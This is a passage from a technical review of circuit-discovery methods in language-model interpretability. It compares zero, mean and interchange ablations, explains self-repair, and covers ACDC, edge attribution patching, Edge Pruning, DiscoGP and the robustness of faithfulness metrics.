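where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the knockout. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head had added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden 38% of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at about 30% across many layers and models, and they advise treating this figure as a rough indication. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, but their calculation gives a share of the direct effect. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair restores 0.5, then 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, which sets negative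 values to 0 and values above 100% to 100%.

Rushing and Nanda compare replacement activations only in their analysis of normalisation. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Knocking it out enlarged the remaining logits on 90.66% of those tokens with activations from other text, 98.75% with means, and 100% with zeros. Zeroing a different head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. No attention or MLP layer comes after that head, so normalisation alone must have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda chose these two heads because both showed the effect clearly, and for at least one head in GPT-2 small, the three replacements changed the normalisation scale by similar amounts. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the scale fixed during the knockout.

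### Components that work against the right answer

Removing a component can also raise the score because the component lowers the logit of the right answer. The Negative Name Mover Heads attend to names just as Name Mover Heads do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues repeated their copying test with the sign of the heads' output reversed, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that such heads keep the model from making confident errors, which training penalises heavily.

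*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a finding by McDougall and colleagues that one attention head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If an upstream component stops promoting that token, such a head has less to suppress, and its weaker suppression appears as self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda give an example with a component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Zeroing P leaves N with nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Zeroing N raises the logit by 0.7x. Measured separately, then, P contributes 0.3x and N contributes -0.7x, which sum to -0.4x rather than the 0.3x they add together.

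This is a different mechanism from an OR gate. N never takes over P's job, and the model loses everything that the pair contributed.

### How the replacement changes the response

Interchange from a prompt with the opposite answer supplies a wrong answer, which later components may resist or amplify. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference on a "Mary" prompt and −2 on a "John" prompt, and only one later component reads its output. That component could be one of three kinds:

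- A counterweight adds −0.4 times what A adds.
- A relay adds 0.4 times what A adds.
- A backup adds 1.4 towards the right name, but only if A has written neither name.

The table gives the total logit difference on a "Mary" prompt.

| Replacement for A | With a counterweight | With a relay | With a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Interchange | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2 |

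Under interchange, the counterweight's contribution goes from −0.8 to +0.8, which works against the wrong name, while the relay's goes from +0.8 to −0.8, which strengthens it. The counterweight compensates by 1.6 under interchange and 0.8 under zeroing, both 40% of the change in A's own contribution. Self-repair measured in logits is therefore hard to compare between studies that used different replacements, unless researchers divide it by that change.

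The backup responds only when A's output is zero, and under interchange A still writes a name. Mean ablation and random interchange also give different results here. As McGrath and colleagues point out, mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas interchange over many prompts averages the effects. If half the prompts have the answer "Mary" and half "John", A's mean is 0, so mean ablation triggers the backup and leaves a logit difference of 1.4. Inserting activations from random prompts gives a logit difference of 2 half the time and −2 the other half, which averages to 0.

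Rushing and Nanda offer a hypothesis that would make real backup heads behave like this one. An early component may write a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head to do it may write another that the task is complete, which keeps later heads from repeating it. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads read, and the backup heads began to copy names. This is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP in between, so it partly checks Wang and colleagues' result with a different replacement value, though it doesn't give a figure to compare with their 5%. Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis, such as early heads that seem to have no backups.

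### Placing the replacements on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues measured how compensation changes as a component's signal fades. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experiment moved these neurons along a scale λ:

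$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here v is the inserted activation, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, as in interchange.

Under the formula, setting an activation to zero can move it far from neutral. Take a neuron whose activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives λ = −4 on the true statement, which is four times as far from neutral as interchange. On the false statement it gives λ = +4, which exaggerates the evidence for the correct answer. Replacing the activation with its mean over a balanced set of statements gives a λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 for a particular pair.

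The contribution of later neurons and similar small units changed almost linearly with λ between 1 and −1. Of the 81 units that the chosen neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ±½, where they explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

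They conclude that self-repair is opposition that already existed and that a knockout only releases. The straight line is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until most of the signal is gone. But they studied mainly one task and chose the 81 units because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair goes further than the evidence. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping one neuron's value between two nearly identical statements does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

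No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much self-repair occurs separately for zero, mean and interchange replacements. Ahmad and colleagues compared all three on one scale, but they measured the response by moving activations towards those of a partner prompt, with a learned perturbation as a second check. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well each replacement finds backup heads, but did not measure how much those heads compensate.

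*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced performance by about 41%, and replacing them with their means reduced it by about 36%, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Both figures are losses after any compensation by the rest of the model, so the two replacements could cause different amounts of damage and compensation but similar drops in performance. Measuring the heads' direct effects under each replacement would separate the damage from the compensation.

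## How circuits are searched for, and what each method puts in place of a removed edge

The effect of a knockout depends on which other parts are still active, so researchers can't reliably find a circuit by testing each edge once in the intact model. They can't test every combination either, since the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small allow 2^32,491 of them. Each search algorithm therefore combines a shortcut for choosing which edges to remove with a choice of what to put in their place.

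ACDC tests edges one at a time. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which uses a gradient to rank all the edges at once. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn a mask for every edge. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combined attribution patching with Edge Pruning. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) learned masks and replaced most of the removed edges with constants.

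| Search | Interchange | Zero | Mean or other constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests parts one at a time | ACDC | ACDC, in a second set of runs | García-Carrasco and colleagues' method |
| Ranks parts by a gradient | Edge attribution patching | Head importance scores | – |
| Learns masks | Edge Pruning; attribution patching followed by Edge Pruning | DiscoGP; subnetwork probing; Edge Pruning on compiled models | Decompiling to RASP; circuits in weight-sparse transformers |

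Some methods appear twice because their search works with more than one replacement.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the unmodified model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of the full model G.
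3. Go to the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
4. Replace the edge's activation with the stored one, keeping all the replacements made so far, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier node.

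The condition for removing an edge e is

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The procedure doesn't depend on where the stored activations come from, so a researcher can skip step 1 and use zeros instead.

In the toy model with two heads, ACDC can find two circuits with no edge in common at the same threshold, depending on what replaces a removed edge. Head A determines whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John", and head B writes the same vector on every prompt to signal that a name comes next. With the threshold τ set to 0.5 and interchange as the replacement, removing B adds nothing to the KL divergence and removing A adds 1.46, so ACDC keeps only A. With zeros, removing A adds 0.32 and removing B adds at least 1.01, so ACDC keeps only B.

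Because ACDC tests each edge in a partly reduced model, its results depend on the order of testing. If either of two edges is enough for a behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one task on which the order changed their results.

The threshold also limits how much divergence each removal can add, but not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 would produce a circuit with a divergence of 1.

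On the task of completing a year with a later one, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less good at finding components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it recovered the Negative Name Mover Heads only at very small thresholds, and not at all when Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence. Some of the small IOI circuits they optimised for logit difference had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 3.6 for the full model.

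### The same searches with zeros

Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with zeros as the replacement, using ACDC and two older methods they had adapted to accept either kind. On each of three tasks, they measured how well each method recovered a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. One of these, the docstring task, is to predict the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

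| Search | Replacement | Docstring | Later year | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Interchange | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | Zero | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| Subnetwork probing | Interchange | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Subnetwork probing | Zero | 0.428 | 0.163 | 0.486 |
| Head importance scores | Interchange | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| Head importance scores | Zero | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.792 |

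For ACDC and subnetwork probing, the choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of search method. With interchange, the two methods scored within 0.05 of each other on every task, but switching subnetwork probing to zeros lowered its score by 0.34 to 0.64. The same switch hardly changed head importance scores.

This is weaker evidence against zeros than it looks, because the reference circuits were themselves worked out using interchange, which gives a search that uses it an advantage. Zeros did better on two small transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a known program into a transformer's weights, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. ACDC scored a perfect 1.000 on both with zeros, against 0.679 and 0.200 with interchange. A likely reason is that a component with nothing to contribute writes zero in a compiled model, which is not generally true in a trained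 one.

### Edge attribution patching: ranking edges by a gradient

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of nodes. This makes it slow for a large model, although Syed and colleagues overstate the growth when they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every interchange from the slope of the score. Let L be the score, such as the logit difference, and let e_clean and e_corr be an edge's activations on the two prompts. Then

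$$L(\text{edge patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^T\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the outputs again, and make one backward pass to get the gradients.
3. Compute the estimate for each edge, average it over many pairs of prompts, and take its absolute value.
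4. Keep the k edges with the largest values.

One backward pass is enough to score all the edges because each node's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs. Changing one term changes the sum by the same amount, so all the edges into a node share one gradient. An edge's score is the dot product of that gradient with the change in the earlier component's output.

The score L can't be the KL divergence from the full model, because every edge would then get a score of zero. That divergence is zero when nothing is patched and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific scores such as logit difference instead.

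In the toy model the estimate is exact because the logit difference is a linear function of head A's output. It fails when the function is nonlinear. In the earlier example, one component outputs +1 or −1 and a later component squares it. Patching −1 in place of +1 doesn't change the square, but the estimate is −4 because the slope at +1 is 2 and the output changes by −2. The estimate can also be close to zero when patching has an effect. This can happen when an MLP neuron is off on the clean prompt and on for the corrupted one, because its slope on the clean prompt can be close to zero even though patching would switch it on.

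On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. For several of the edges with the largest errors, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The score followed a curve, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect.

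Despite these errors, the ranking matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even if the individual estimates are poor, as long as most of the important edges are near the top.

Scoring every edge in the intact model causes a different problem. If either of two edges is enough for a behaviour, patching one leaves the other working, so both may get low scores and the search can discard both, whereas ACDC would have kept one.

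A later variant, EAP-IG, reduces the problem with curved responses by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. In the squaring example, the average slope between +1 and −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG performed best on average on the MIB benchmark.

### Edge Pruning: learned masks with corrupted activations

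Bhaskar and colleagues treat the search as one optimisation problem, in which they look for the circuit that has the lowest KL divergence from the full model while removing at least a given share of the edges. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from j to i a trainable mask z between 0 and 1. What node i receives from component j is

$$z\,y_j + (1 - z)\,\tilde{y}_j$$

where y_j is the component's output in the current run and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt. A removed edge therefore carries ỹ_j, so Edge Pruning uses the same knockout as ACDC despite its name.

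Setting a mask between 0 and 1 is also a kind of knockout. In the toy model, a mask of 0.5 on head A mixes (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally, giving (0, 0), the head's mean. A circuit made of such mixtures would be hard to interpret, so the masks have to end up at 0 or 1. Edge Pruning encourages this by sampling each mask value z randomly during training, using nearly the same formula as subnetwork probing. Training adjusts one number per mask, log α. When log α is −4, z is exactly 0 in about 92% of draws, and when log α is +4, z is exactly 1 equally often.

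The penalty that controls the circuit's size compares the current sparsity s (the share of edges removed) with a target t:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1\,(t - s) + \lambda_2\,(t - s)^2$$

Training adjusts the masks to lower the sum of the KL divergence and this penalty, while adjusting λ_1 and λ_2 to raise that sum. As long as the circuit is too large, the penalty keeps growing until removing edges lowers the sum. The target rises from 0 during most of the run, so training removes edges gradually.

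Bhaskar and colleagues struggled to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. They added a mask for each node and multiplied it by the masks on the node's outgoing edges, which let the search remove many edges in one step. At the end, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1, choosing the cutoff so that the share of edges kept equaled the average mask.

Edge Pruning adjusts all the masks together, so it can account for interactions between edges. If either of two edges is enough, removing both would increase the KL term, while keeping both would increase the penalty.

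### Speed and faithfulness on IOI

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates. They used each method to search GPT-2 small for a circuit of roughly 1,100 edges, a sparsity of about 96.6%. They measured KL divergence on 36,084 other sentences and ran everything on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples: KL | Time | 400 examples: KL | Time | 100,000 examples: KL | Time |
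|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

All three methods use interchange, so their results differ because of how they search. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took less than a sixth of ACDC's time, and its circuit had about a quarter of the divergence. By this measure, ACDC's circuit did worse than a model that gave each of the two names a probability of one half, which would have a divergence of about 0.69. Elsewhere in the same work, Edge Pruning matched an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges.

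Edge attribution patching has to process all 100,000 examples, while Edge Pruning takes a fixed 3,000 steps of 32 examples each, so its running time barely depends on the size of the data set.

Edge Pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the quantity in the table, which an attribution score cannot do. Its lead was much smaller on simpler tasks. The methods were about equally faithful at low sparsity on IOI sentences from a single template and on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". On the task of completing a year with a later one, edge attribution patching performed better than ACDC at very high sparsity.

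A search that adjusts more than 30,000 learned masks might also assemble a circuit that reproduces the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues tested this by searching models whose weights they had shuffled, where there should be no circuit to find. Subnetwork probing still lowered the divergence, especially with zeros as the replacement values, and they took this as a sign that it is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

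Testing Edge Pruning's circuits on unseen sentences rules out simple memorisation of the examples but not this kind of invention. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a more informative check, removing each circuit edge once from the full model and once from the circuit. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, possibly because the full model has backups that the search left out.

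### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges. ACDC would take about 26 days to test them all, even if it ran as fast as it did in Bhaskar and colleagues' 200-example run on GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning took around 35 hours per circuit on this model, using 32 H100 processors.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using prompts with only an instruction, and another using prompts with three solved examples.

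| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the overlap of 653 is good evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy drops when each circuit runs on the other kind of prompt, which suggests that some of the mechanisms differ.

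While the 1,041 edges evaluate the expressions, the other 3.87 million edges still carry activations from a corrupted prompt. These activations can supply shared context, such as the fact that the answer must be "True" or "False", which may partly explain why the circuit can be so small.

Edge Pruning can replace removed edges with zeros instead of corrupted activations. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for the two compiled Tracr models, following Conmy and colleagues, and recovered both circuits perfectly.

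### DiscoGP: learned masks with zeros

DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, also learns masks by gradient descent, but it multiplies each removed part by 0 and puts nothing in its place. It can mask edges, individual weights, or both. Neither the search nor the scoring uses corrupted prompts.

Each mask has a trainable number l. During training, DiscoGP draws two random numbers U_1 and U_2 between 0 and 1 and computes

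$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\Big(l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big)\right), \qquad m = \big[\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{detach} + s$$

where T sets how sharply s tends towards 0 or 1. The first term in the formula for m is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, so m is always exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, the bracket counts as a constant and the gradient flows through the remaining s. This trick, called a straight-through estimator, means that the model always runs with each part fully on or fully off, whereas Edge Pruning sometimes runs with mixtures.

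DiscoGP minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{faith} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{complete} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

The faithfulness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{faith} = -\sum_i \log p_{m}\big(\hat{y}^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

where ŷ is the answer that the full model prefers on prompt x, and p_m is the probability the circuit gives it. This pushes the circuit to choose the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't ask the circuit to reproduce the probabilities of the other tokens.

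The completeness loss applies to the complement, which DiscoGP obtains by reversing every mask. If the task has K possible answers y_1 to y_K,

$$\mathcal{L}_{complete} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log p_{1-m}\big(y_k \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

This loss is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. It is higher when the complement still gives the right answer or assigns high probability to the wrong one.

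The sparsity loss is the expected share of edges kept plus the expected share of weights kept. Each expected share is the average of σ(l), the probability that a mask is 1, over the edges or the weights.

ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning have no counterpart to the completeness loss, which affects the search when either of two edges is enough for the task. If the circuit contains only one of them, the complement contains the other and can still do the task. The completeness loss then favors adding the second edge to the circuit, but the sparsity loss favors leaving it out, so the result depends on the weights λ_c and λ_s.

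After the search, Yu and colleagues delete any remaining nodes and edges that are cut off from the input or the output, reasoning that these can't affect the prediction. This is true of parts with no path to the output, but a component with no path from the input can still output a constant because its biases remain, and deleting it removes that constant. The same clean-up would be exact in a circuit that uses interchange, because a component whose incoming edges all carry corrupted activations produces exactly its corrupted output, which is what later components would receive if its outgoing edges were removed.

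Yu and colleagues report a much lower KL divergence for DiscoGP than for ACDC on IOI, measured over the possible answers only. With edge masks alone, DiscoGP reached 0.032 while keeping 2.97% of the edges, and ACDC reached 0.731 while keeping 2.45%. However, the methods differed in the replacement they used during the search as well as in how they searched. ACDC had searched with corrupted activations, but Yu and colleagues scored its circuit with zeros, the replacement DiscoGP had optimised for. The same problem affects DiscoGP's advantage in accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude from results like these that methods based on optimisation tend to outperform heuristic ones. Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment supports that conclusion better, since it used the same replacement throughout.

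### Combining the searches

Edge attribution patching is fast but often inaccurate, so several researchers have used it to reduce the number of edges a slower method has to search. Syed and colleagues ran it on the docstring task and then ran ACDC on the edges that remained. The combination recovered the known circuit better than edge attribution patching alone.

Gu and colleagues did the same with Edge Pruning. They set a low threshold for the attribution scores, so that the first stage discards only the least promising edges, and they use the scores to set the starting values of the masks. Both stages use corrupted activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at a sparsity of about 94%, the results were:

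| Method | Agreement with the known circuit | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Both | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The combination took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and found a circuit of about the same quality. Gu and colleagues also note that the combination kept all four S-Inhibition Heads, while edge attribution patching alone lost some of them at high sparsity. These heads have low individual scores, but a lenient threshold in the first stage keeps them for the second stage, which can measure their joint effect.

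The saving is modest, and Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one small model. A comparison on a model like CodeLlama-13B, where Edge Pruning needs dozens of processors, would matter most.

### Learned masks with constants

Huang and colleagues used a search to turn small transformers into readable programs written in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first translated the whole model into a program with the same behaviour, then looked for a much smaller program that still gave the same answers. The full translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they expanded and reduced it in stages.

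The search follows Li and Janson's work on optimal ablation. It trains a gate for each connection to minimize the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the number of open gates. It replaces each removed input to an MLP or to the final prediction with a constant, which it can store in the later operation or its bias. The finished program therefore doesn't need a corrupted prompt.

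Removed inputs to the attention scores are replaced differently. In these programs, an attention score is a sum of terms, each of which compares one kind of information at two positions. Huang and colleagues replace a removed term with either 0 or a term that depends only on the position being attended to. Zero is a natural choice because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a term of zero favors no position.

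A program is accepted if it matches the original model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method often found short programs for models that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but it failed on models that couldn't. All the models were small and had learned formal tasks such as copying or matching brackets.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* replaces the activation of each removed node with a mean. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes. In the sparsest of the paper's models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. The search learns a mask for each node by minimising the task loss plus the size of the circuit. The masks are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass, with a smooth approximation for the gradient, much as in DiscoGP.

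When the search deletes a node, it fixes that node's activation at its mean over the model's training data, which is general Python code. Mean ablations in IOI studies instead average over prompts built to resemble the task. This difference affects how much the circuit has to compute. For example, one task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A mean over prompts for this task would preserve what they share, such as the presence of an open string, but a mean over general code preserves much less of that, so the circuit has to supply it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it includes one neuron that detects quotation marks of either kind and another that tells the two kinds apart.

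## Whether a circuit still works when everything else is switched off

A circuit search produces a list of components or edges. To test whether these are enough to produce the behaviour, researchers knock out everything else in the model and measure how well it still performs the task. A circuit may pass this test with one choice of replacement values for the knocked-out parts and fail with another.

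### The choices behind a faithfulness score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define a test of whether a circuit still works when everything else is switched off. The table shows the choices made in two well-known studies.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues (IOI) | Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
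| How finely to divide the model | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLPs |
| What to knock out | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes | edges |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, interchange | mean | interchange |
| Token positions | all, or only some | only some | all |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt | corrupt |
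| Set to change | the circuit or its complement | complement | complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, and no two made all six choices the same way. Researchers also have to choose a measure, such as logit difference or KL divergence.

The last two rows combine into four tests, each with its own idea of success:

- Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour.
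- Corrupting the complement in a clean run should leave the behaviour intact.
- Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back.
- Restoring the complement in a corrupted run should not bring it back.

A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring its clean activations in a corrupted run or by corrupting every edge outside it. The first test is easier to pass, because the stored clean activations can include contributions from components outside the circuit. In the second, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only along the circuit's own edges.

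### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for their IOI circuit, meaning that its average logit difference was that share of the full model's (about 3.1 out of 3.56). They kept each circuit head's output only at the token positions where they thought it contributed to the task, and replaced all other head outputs with their three-name means.

Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again with three of the choices changed. The results ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, to above 100%, where it puts the right name further ahead than the full model does.

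| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Knock out edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| Use interchange instead of means | lower (statistically clear for nodes, but not for edges) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | lower |

A node test keeps every connection between circuit heads, including those Wang and colleagues never claimed were part of the circuit, while an edge test keeps only the claimed ones. Knocking out edges at specific token positions therefore matches their hypothesis most closely, but it gave a median score well above 100%. This suggests that some of the removed edges had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer, so the circuit omits part of what determines that preference.

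All these tests used means or interchange. Two patching-based knockouts can thus disagree widely about one circuit, before anyone tries zeros.

The score also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences averaged to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. The score was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") than when it came second.

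### Averages and single prompts

The score even depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit by dividing first.

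The scores varied greatly between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme values come from dividing by a very small number. If the full model's logit difference in favor of the right name is only 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000%. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. A circuit can reach a good average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, and Miller and colleagues advise reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

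### Yu and colleagues' test with zeros

In the 2024 version of their work, Yu and colleagues set everything outside each circuit to zero and measured the circuit's accuracy. They then reversed the masks and measured the accuracy of the complement, which should be low if the circuit is complete. For a fair comparison, they chose ACDC's threshold so that its circuits had about as many edges as DiscoGP's.

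| Task | Search | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
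| Factual questions | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP, edges only | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.34% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

ACDC's IOI circuit is barely more accurate than guessing between the two names, while DiscoGP's edge-only circuit is always right. On factual questions, which have many possible answers, ACDC's circuit gets one in a thousand right. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier circuits, including Wang and colleagues', are not functionally faithful. But these figures don't test Wang and colleagues' circuit, which consists of 26 heads in a model whose MLPs are all running. ACDC's circuit has about 800 edges and loses every MLP connection that ACDC didn't select.

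ACDC does better on the complement scores. Removing its edges from the full model lowers IOI accuracy to 50.6%, slightly below the 57.5% that results from removing DiscoGP's edges. So ACDC found edges that the model needs under zeroing, although they aren't enough by themselves. None of ACDC's three complements performs well, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' claim that the model still does adequately without such circuits.

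A very low complement score can also mislead. In the agreement task, the model has to prefer the correct pronoun to a wrong one, such as "themselves" to "herself", so guessing would score 50%. A complement that scores 21.0% picks the wrong pronoun most of the time, so it still carries information about the right one. Its preference for the wrong pronoun may be tiny, because DiscoGP trains the complement towards equal probabilities and accuracy doesn't measure how far apart they are.

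### What removing random edges does

If zeroing any 800 edges ruined the model, a low complement score would not be evidence about the circuit. Testing this requires zeroing a random set of edges of the same size, and Yu and colleagues' results don't include that comparison.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, made this comparison with interchange. His method alternates between removing edges and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model relies on fewer edges. He tested it on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The table gives median accuracies, including those for the induction task, in which the model must complete a pair of words that appeared earlier in the prompt.

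| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | As many random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Random removal did little harm except on agreement, so the large drops come from the particular edges in the circuits.

The middle column also shows that the lowest possible score under interchange can be lower than the score for guessing. Senthil Kumar corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, which leaves no right answer, and accuracy fell to about one half. His corrupted prompts for the other tasks have a different right answer, so the removed edges carry evidence for that answer and accuracy can fall to zero. A complement score of 0.00 under interchange is therefore no stronger evidence of completeness than a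 score of 0.50 on a task whose corrupted prompts have no right answer.

### Mismatched knockouts and greedy search

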